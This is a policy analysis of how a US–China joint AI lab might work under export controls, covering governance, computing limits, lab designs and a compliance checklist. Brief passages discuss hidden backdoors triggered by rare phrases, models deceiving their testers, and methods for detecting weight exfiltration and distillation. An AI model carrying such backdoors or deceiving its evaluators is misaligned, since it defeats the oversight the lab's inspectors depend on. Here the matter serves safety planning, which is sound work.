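Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and they plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Outcome on trade |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on safeguards, but no signed agreement | A Board of Trade |
| Washington, September | A channel for handling AI-related incidents | The board began work |
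| Shenzhen, November | Humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI | Discussion, but no new agreement announced |

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed, over the first two meetings, on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. The September outcome comes from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. According to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi asked for safeguards on AI that month, while Trump resisted curbs.

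Under these agreements, officials can warn each other about an accident, or promise to keep a human in charge of a weapon, without giving the other side any technology, such as chips or code. The incident channel could still become useful to a joint lab. If it worked well for a year or two, the governments might let technical staff use it to compare safety tests, and those people would be obvious candidates to run a small shared project.

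The presidents' good personal relationship is less useful. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but a lab's buildings would outlast Trump's presidency.

### Allied governments

France and Japan would have more influence in the example lab than in most of the alternatives. The four members would have equal votes, so France and Japan would decide any question on which the United States and China disagreed. Under MacAskill's plan, Japan and seven other founders would share 15 per cent of the votes, an average of less than 2 per cent each. Belfield expects the United States to consult its partners in an allied project but make the final decisions itself.

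Allies also have something to bargain with. Belfield lists Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies in the chip supply chain, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks these countries could threaten to build a lab without the United States, but he doubts they would carry out the threat, because the East Asian governments rely on American protection against China.

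Because of the same dependence, Japan is unlikely to press Washington to admit China. Japan already faces Chinese export restrictions, and it would not want to pay for a lab that improved Chinese military technology. France has more freedom and might like a lab that neither rival dominated, but a French request alone would not persuade Congress. Allied governments could help more by offering to host inspections or pay for security, which would answer specific American objections.

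### Holding the lab hostage

The laboratory would need to keep an exemption as well as get one. A member that can withdraw a necessary permission can demand concessions from the others, and it can demand more once they have spent money on the laboratory.

Suppose the members spend $4 billion on buildings and power supplies in Zurich, and China pays $1 billion of it. A year later, the United States refuses to license the next generation of chips unless China drops an unrelated trade complaint. If the lab would otherwise close and the buildings would have no other use, China would lose $1 billion by refusing, so it might give up anything worth less than that. Economists call this a hold-up problem. China would anticipate it and would either pay less at the start or insist on some way to retaliate.

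China could retaliate by recalling staff on loan, refusing to release restricted know-how or limiting exports of materials. The lab could lose those staff within days, while an American refusal to license new chips would hurt it gradually, because the old ones would keep working. American officials might prefer the slower measure, since they could reverse it before it did lasting damage.

MacAskill's plan is meant to protect the other founders from an American takeover. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

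Switches of this kind would help China if it were an equal member, but they would also give each member another way to hold the lab hostage. Imagine that each of the example lab's four members has a 5 per cent chance each year of shutting the lab down during a dispute, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so for five years is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If any one of the four members could shut the lab down, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one shutdown over five years would be 64 per cent. If two members had to act in the same year, it would fall to about 7 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and real disputes would not be independent, but the comparison shows why no member should be able to shut the lab down alone. However, China would then need help from France or Japan to stop an American takeover.

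Dividing the weights works better. With four founders, a two-thirds rule means three must agree. Neither the United States nor China could block the others alone, and no two members could take the model for themselves. Dividing the weights would not help with chips, because BIS could still refuse to license them whatever the other three members wanted.

An exemption lasts longest when ending it would hurt the government that granted it. Congress kept renewing the waivers for Russian flights because NASA had no other way to reach the International Space Station. The joint lab would need to give the United States something it could not easily replace, such as reliable knowledge of what China's best researchers were doing. Providing that knowledge would require China to send those researchers to the lab, which it is unlikely to do while it expects the United States to end the exemption.

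### What could change these positions

The forecasts below are judgements, since no comparable lab exists from which to calculate them.

| Event | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the chip bills | December 2026 | Likely; the lab would then probably need help from Congress to get the newest chips |
| The trade truce ends | 10 January 2027 | Another extension is more likely than not; a collapse would stop serious talks about a lab |
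| A new President takes office | January 2029 | Chip policy will probably change, but the direction is unclear |
| Chinese chips match the best American ones | Probably not before 2029 | The United States would have less to protect, and China less reason to join |
| An AI accident seriously harms both countries | Unpredictable | The likeliest cause of a sudden agreement, though perhaps to stop frontier work instead of sharing it |

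The chance that the United States will exempt a frontier lab with China as an equal member before January 2029 is probably below 5 per cent. Permission for a small joint project on safety tests, whose results both sides intend to publish, is more likely, perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. It would need much less from BIS and nothing from Congress, and it would fit the two governments' existing incident channel. If Washington granted a full exemption by regulation, it would probably change or withdraw it within five years.

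MacAskill wrote his plan partly in case a shock suddenly changed political opinion. He thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve itself very quickly, but he thinks they will more likely treat AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet. Even leaders who did expect rapid self-improvement might disagree about China, with some wanting to include Chinese scientists in the project and others wanting to finish before China does.

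## Running the lab without a full exemption

Since the United States is unlikely to grant a full exemption before 2029, the members would have to design the lab to comply with existing rules. They could publish everything, work only on safety, keep each member's hardware and code separate, or let China use the models without having copies of them. Under all four designs, Americans would still need permission to help Chinese military intelligence or weapons projects, and the lab might still need licences to show Chinese staff restricted chip designs.

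### How far the computing allowance goes

A data centre in Zurich can give Chinese companies 12,000,000 TPP, or 757 of the example lab's 50,000 chips, before its suppliers need a licence. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so dividing by 16 gives the allowance in 16-bit operations:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

At 40 per cent of the rated speed, the 757 chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A frontier model trained with 10²⁶ operations would therefore take:

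10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

Training with 8-bit numbers might halve that time, but training on all 50,000 of the lab's chips would take only two months even at 16 bits. The allowance is too small to train a frontier model for Chinese companies, but a model a hundredth of that size would fit and take about 39 days.

Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (learned numbers) to produce each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 200 billion operations per token. Even at 10 per cent of their rated speed, the 757 chips could produce 375,000 tokens per second. That is enough to serve 7,500 people at once at 50 tokens per second each, or to complete 100,000 test tasks of 20,000 tokens each in about 90 minutes. The model size and the 10 per cent are assumptions, but the chips could still handle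 testing if the actual output were several times lower.

### An open lab

An open lab would publish all its code, weights and findings. The EAR does not cover published material, and the fundamental-research exclusion would protect most unpublished results as long as nobody could stop the researchers from publishing. The 200 Chinese employees could then join every project from the start. This would require every member, including the United States, to give up any right to hold back a paper.

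Publishing also helps with the export controls on chips. If the lab trained a model only for its four members, BIS might decide that some of the computing was "for" China. If the lab gave the model to everyone, the computing would be no more for China than for any other country. Suppliers would still want BIS to confirm that, and to confirm that the lab is not itself a Chinese entity. Chinese engineers might need Beijing's permission to publish methods that are listed in its catalogue of restricted technologies.

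The lab would have to avoid any research that is dangerous to publish. It could not responsibly look for flaws in encryption, or test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, if it had to publish whatever it found. A developer of frontier models has to run such tests, so an open lab should stay well behind the frontier.

Missing results would be one sign of a breach, so the lab could register every project with a publication date and investigate any that were overdue. Other signs would be a private copy of the shared code or a manager asking staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

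### A lab for safety research and testing

The second design drops frontier training and keeps the work that all the members want done. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful guide to what that work could include. It considers four risks of working with a rival:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere.
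- It may help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It may expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply these to four areas of research. The last column of the table shows how the export rules apply to the example lab.

| Area | Their judgement | US export rules in the example lab |
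|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems and data centres | Easier | Few problems with software checks; possible licences for work on chip designs |
| Protocols: shared standards and procedures | Easier | Very few problems, and the 2024 standards rule can cover blacklisted participants |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research tools | Harder | Few problems with open software; licences for computing above the threshold |
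| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Harder | Few problems with most test code; possible licences where tests use weapons knowledge |

The paper considers verification safer because it usually confirms something the other side has already said. Checking how much computing a training run used does not improve the model. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors could still learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner could build a way to fake compliance into the tools. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

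Protocols mostly contain common knowledge, such as what counts as an AI incident, so they reveal little. The main danger is that governments use the process to promote their own interests.

Shared computers are riskier because a partner can use them to build something harmful. Evaluations are difficult because testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they use can also make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" started as one of these techniques, and some developers now build it into their products. A test of hacking ability may also require details of real networks, unlike a test for false or biased answers.

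The paper compares risks but does not measure benefits or identify which projects would need licences. Licensing needs can differ greatly between projects. Building a tamper-proof meter into an AI chip is verification work, but it might require design documents that the lab cannot show its Chinese staff. Most evaluation code would need no licence. The lab should therefore start with verification methods that do not depend on how the chip works, and with tests for ordinary failures such as false answers.

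In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which set a precedent for sharing safety technology that can be separated from the weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

The example lab could do this work with a few thousand chips, and Chinese institutes outside the lab would use at most 757 of them. The paper proposes that a shared research cluster could also be a trial site for verification methods, so the lab could test its monitoring tools on its own machines. The lab would need licences only if it exceeded the threshold, handled restricted chip designs or counted as a Chinese entity.

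This design rules out frontier training and any test that draws on secret military knowledge. The lab would also depend on AI companies to let it test their models. The clearest sign of a breach would be a job that ran for weeks on most of the chips, since tests normally finish in hours. If a company's model suddenly did much better on the lab's private tests than on similar public ones, that would suggest someone had leaked the questions.

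### Joint testing so far

Allies have already tested models together. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. An international network of such institutes, which does not include China, ran a pilot exercise using British and Singaporean software. In July 2025 members of the network, including France and Japan, published results from joint tests of AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

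The American and Chinese governments are at an earlier stage. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The White House statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promises an exchange of views, and joint tests would go much further.

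Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought the two countries could work together on crisis management and shared cybersecurity weaknesses. But Bucknall and colleagues consider tests of hacking ability sensitive, so the joint lab might do better to begin with tests for false or biased answers.

Rivals struggle to agree on testing each other's models even when no export law stands in the way. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that in 2026 the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies in the same city can get that close without agreeing, the joint lab should allow plenty of time to negotiate its first test.

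### A divided lab

In a divided lab, each member would own its hardware and code, much as the space station's partners own their modules. The example lab could put 12,500 chips in each of Virginia, Paris, Tokyo and Shanghai, and keep a small office in Zurich to compare results. Only test scores, papers and requests in an agreed format would pass between the sites.

China's membership would not create a need for chip licences at the American, French and Japanese sites, because China would neither own nor use the chips there. China could apply for H200s under the January 2026 policy or use Chinese chips. Chinese chips could be a problem for American staff, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend 910 chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules. Americans should get advice from BIS before they run anything on Chinese chips.

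With 12,500 H100-class chips, each member could train a 10²⁶-operation model in about eight months. The members could not train one together without connecting their sites, and BIS might then count the sites as linked data centres. Researchers also could not look inside one another's systems. If the Shanghai model deceived its testers half as often as the Virginia model, the researchers could publish the difference but might never find out what caused it.

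The lab could easily detect large breaches by flagging any transfer much too big to be test scores. A day's scores fit in a few megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. The lab would probably miss an engineer who described a training method in conversation.

Four national projects that share test results would be the easiest design to license if the members want frontier models, but they would hardly be a joint lab and would do little to slow a race.

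### A lab that China can query

The lab could instead train one model and let China use it over a network. Chinese ministries and companies would send questions and receive answers, but would never hold the weights or see chip-level code. American, French and Japanese staff would maintain the system.

If the machines were in Virginia, this would probably need no licence under current rules, although Commerce could change that by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. In Zurich, the lab would set aside a fixed block of up to 757 chips for Chinese companies, which should serve thousands of users at a time. It would need a licence to give them more, and perhaps also to train the shared model.

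Chinese researchers could not retrain the model, write its low-level code or copy it for study. They could still do some research on its internal workings if the lab ran their experiments for them. A researcher in Beijing might submit a program that measures which parts of the model are active when it lies, and receive the measurements once a reviewer had checked them.

The most likely breach is distillation, training a second model on the first one's answers. The lab should look for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of varied questions at all hours. Someone might also try to smuggle out the weights disguised as answers. At about four bytes per token, the whole Chinese allowance is 1.5 megabytes per second, so sending a terabyte would take more than a week and leave no capacity for real users. Limits on each account would make the transfer far slower.

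### Second-class membership

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would offer cheap, restricted access to countries outside the project, provided they stopped training frontier models. If full membership gave China only the same access, it might reasonably ask why it should pay a quarter of the costs.

The lab could restrict all four members equally. Each would query the model, and the lab would divide the encrypted weights among them, as MacAskill proposes for his founders. The country with the machines would still have the most power. If the members would not accept equal limits, China should pay only for what it uses. A safety lab would avoid most of this dispute because it would have no frontier model to withhold.

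### Safety staff who cannot see everything

Restricted access could also make the lab less safe. A Chinese researcher who can query a model but not read its training code may miss a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates. In a divided lab, nobody could inspect all four systems.

The lab can partly address this by choosing inspectors who may lawfully see more. French and Japanese staff can read most American code in Zurich without a licence, and could tell all the members whether they had found a hidden instruction without showing anyone the code. Beijing would have to let them see Chinese code too. The inspectors would also need enough time and skill to find a hidden instruction, and China would have to trust their word.

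The lab also needs rules on when people must speak up. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. The plan is for an all-American government project, but the joint lab could use the same triggers. The paper also recommends a channel for dissent that resolves complaints instead of just recording them. These measures would not remove blind spots, so the lab should not release a model if no qualified person has been able to inspect an important part of it.

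### Delay

Getting an export licence can take longer than training a model. Researchers who have to wait for a licence for every file will either give up or start breaking the rules.

The lab should therefore avoid needing licences for daily work. It could keep restricted chip material away from shared projects and apply early for the few licences it cannot avoid. A safety lab could work this way most of the time, but a frontier lab in Zurich with many Chinese corporate users could not, because it would keep needing licences for new chips.

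Urgent warnings need a faster route. The members could agree in advance on a short form for identifying the dangerous system and what to switch off, without explaining how the attack works. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that in its first year cut the time for a report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A warning between rivals would take longer because someone would have to check what it revealed, but it should still take hours rather than months.

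### Leaks through people

People in the lab learn from one another however carefully it protects its files. *AI entanglements*, a study of research ties between Europe and China by the German think tank MERICS, points out that knowledge can pass during research as well as through published papers. It found nearly 37,000 joint AI papers from 2017 to 2022. ETH Zurich, the technical university in the example lab's city, was one of the few institutions in continental Europe with more than 1,000 of them.

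A joint lab would probably make this worse. MERICS counted 16,386 joint papers with Chinese institutions controlled by the military or closely tied to it. A researcher who left Zurich for one of those institutions would take everything she remembered with her.

But most of what she remembered would be lawful to share. The lab can protect the small remainder by limiting it to a few people and not hiring from institutions with military ties. MERICS notes that knowledge also flows the other way, with China ahead in fields such as computer vision. If the members cannot accept that their staff will learn from one another, they should choose the divided lab or not build a lab at all.

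### A checklist for the members

The order of the steps matters because a lab cannot choose a site before it knows what it will bring there, or apply for a licence before it knows who will use the item. The members should return to the first step whenever a government changes its rules.

| Step | What the lab should do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify | List every chip, program, dataset and manual, with its origin and the laws that cover it. Ask for written rulings on doubtful items. | Staff are using something that is not on the list. |
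| 2. Choose a site | Compare sites for the chosen design. Ask BIS whether the lab counts as Chinese before ordering anything. | A supplier asks who the lab's ultimate parent is, and nobody can answer. |
| 3. Assign access | Grant access by project. Check each person's nationality and employer under US and Chinese law. | People share passwords, or a temporary permission never ends. |
| 4. Seek licences | Apply for all the uses the members expect, including Chinese use planned for later years. | A project starts while its application is still pending. |
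| 5. Record | Log who opened each controlled file and how much computing each organisation used. Keep the records for at least five years, as the EAR require. | The logs have gaps, or the recorded computing does not match the electricity bill. |
| 6. Plan for revocation | Practise cutting off one member or supplier within a day. Agree on refunds and keep spare parts. | In a drill, the lab can cut off one group only by switching the system off for everyone. |
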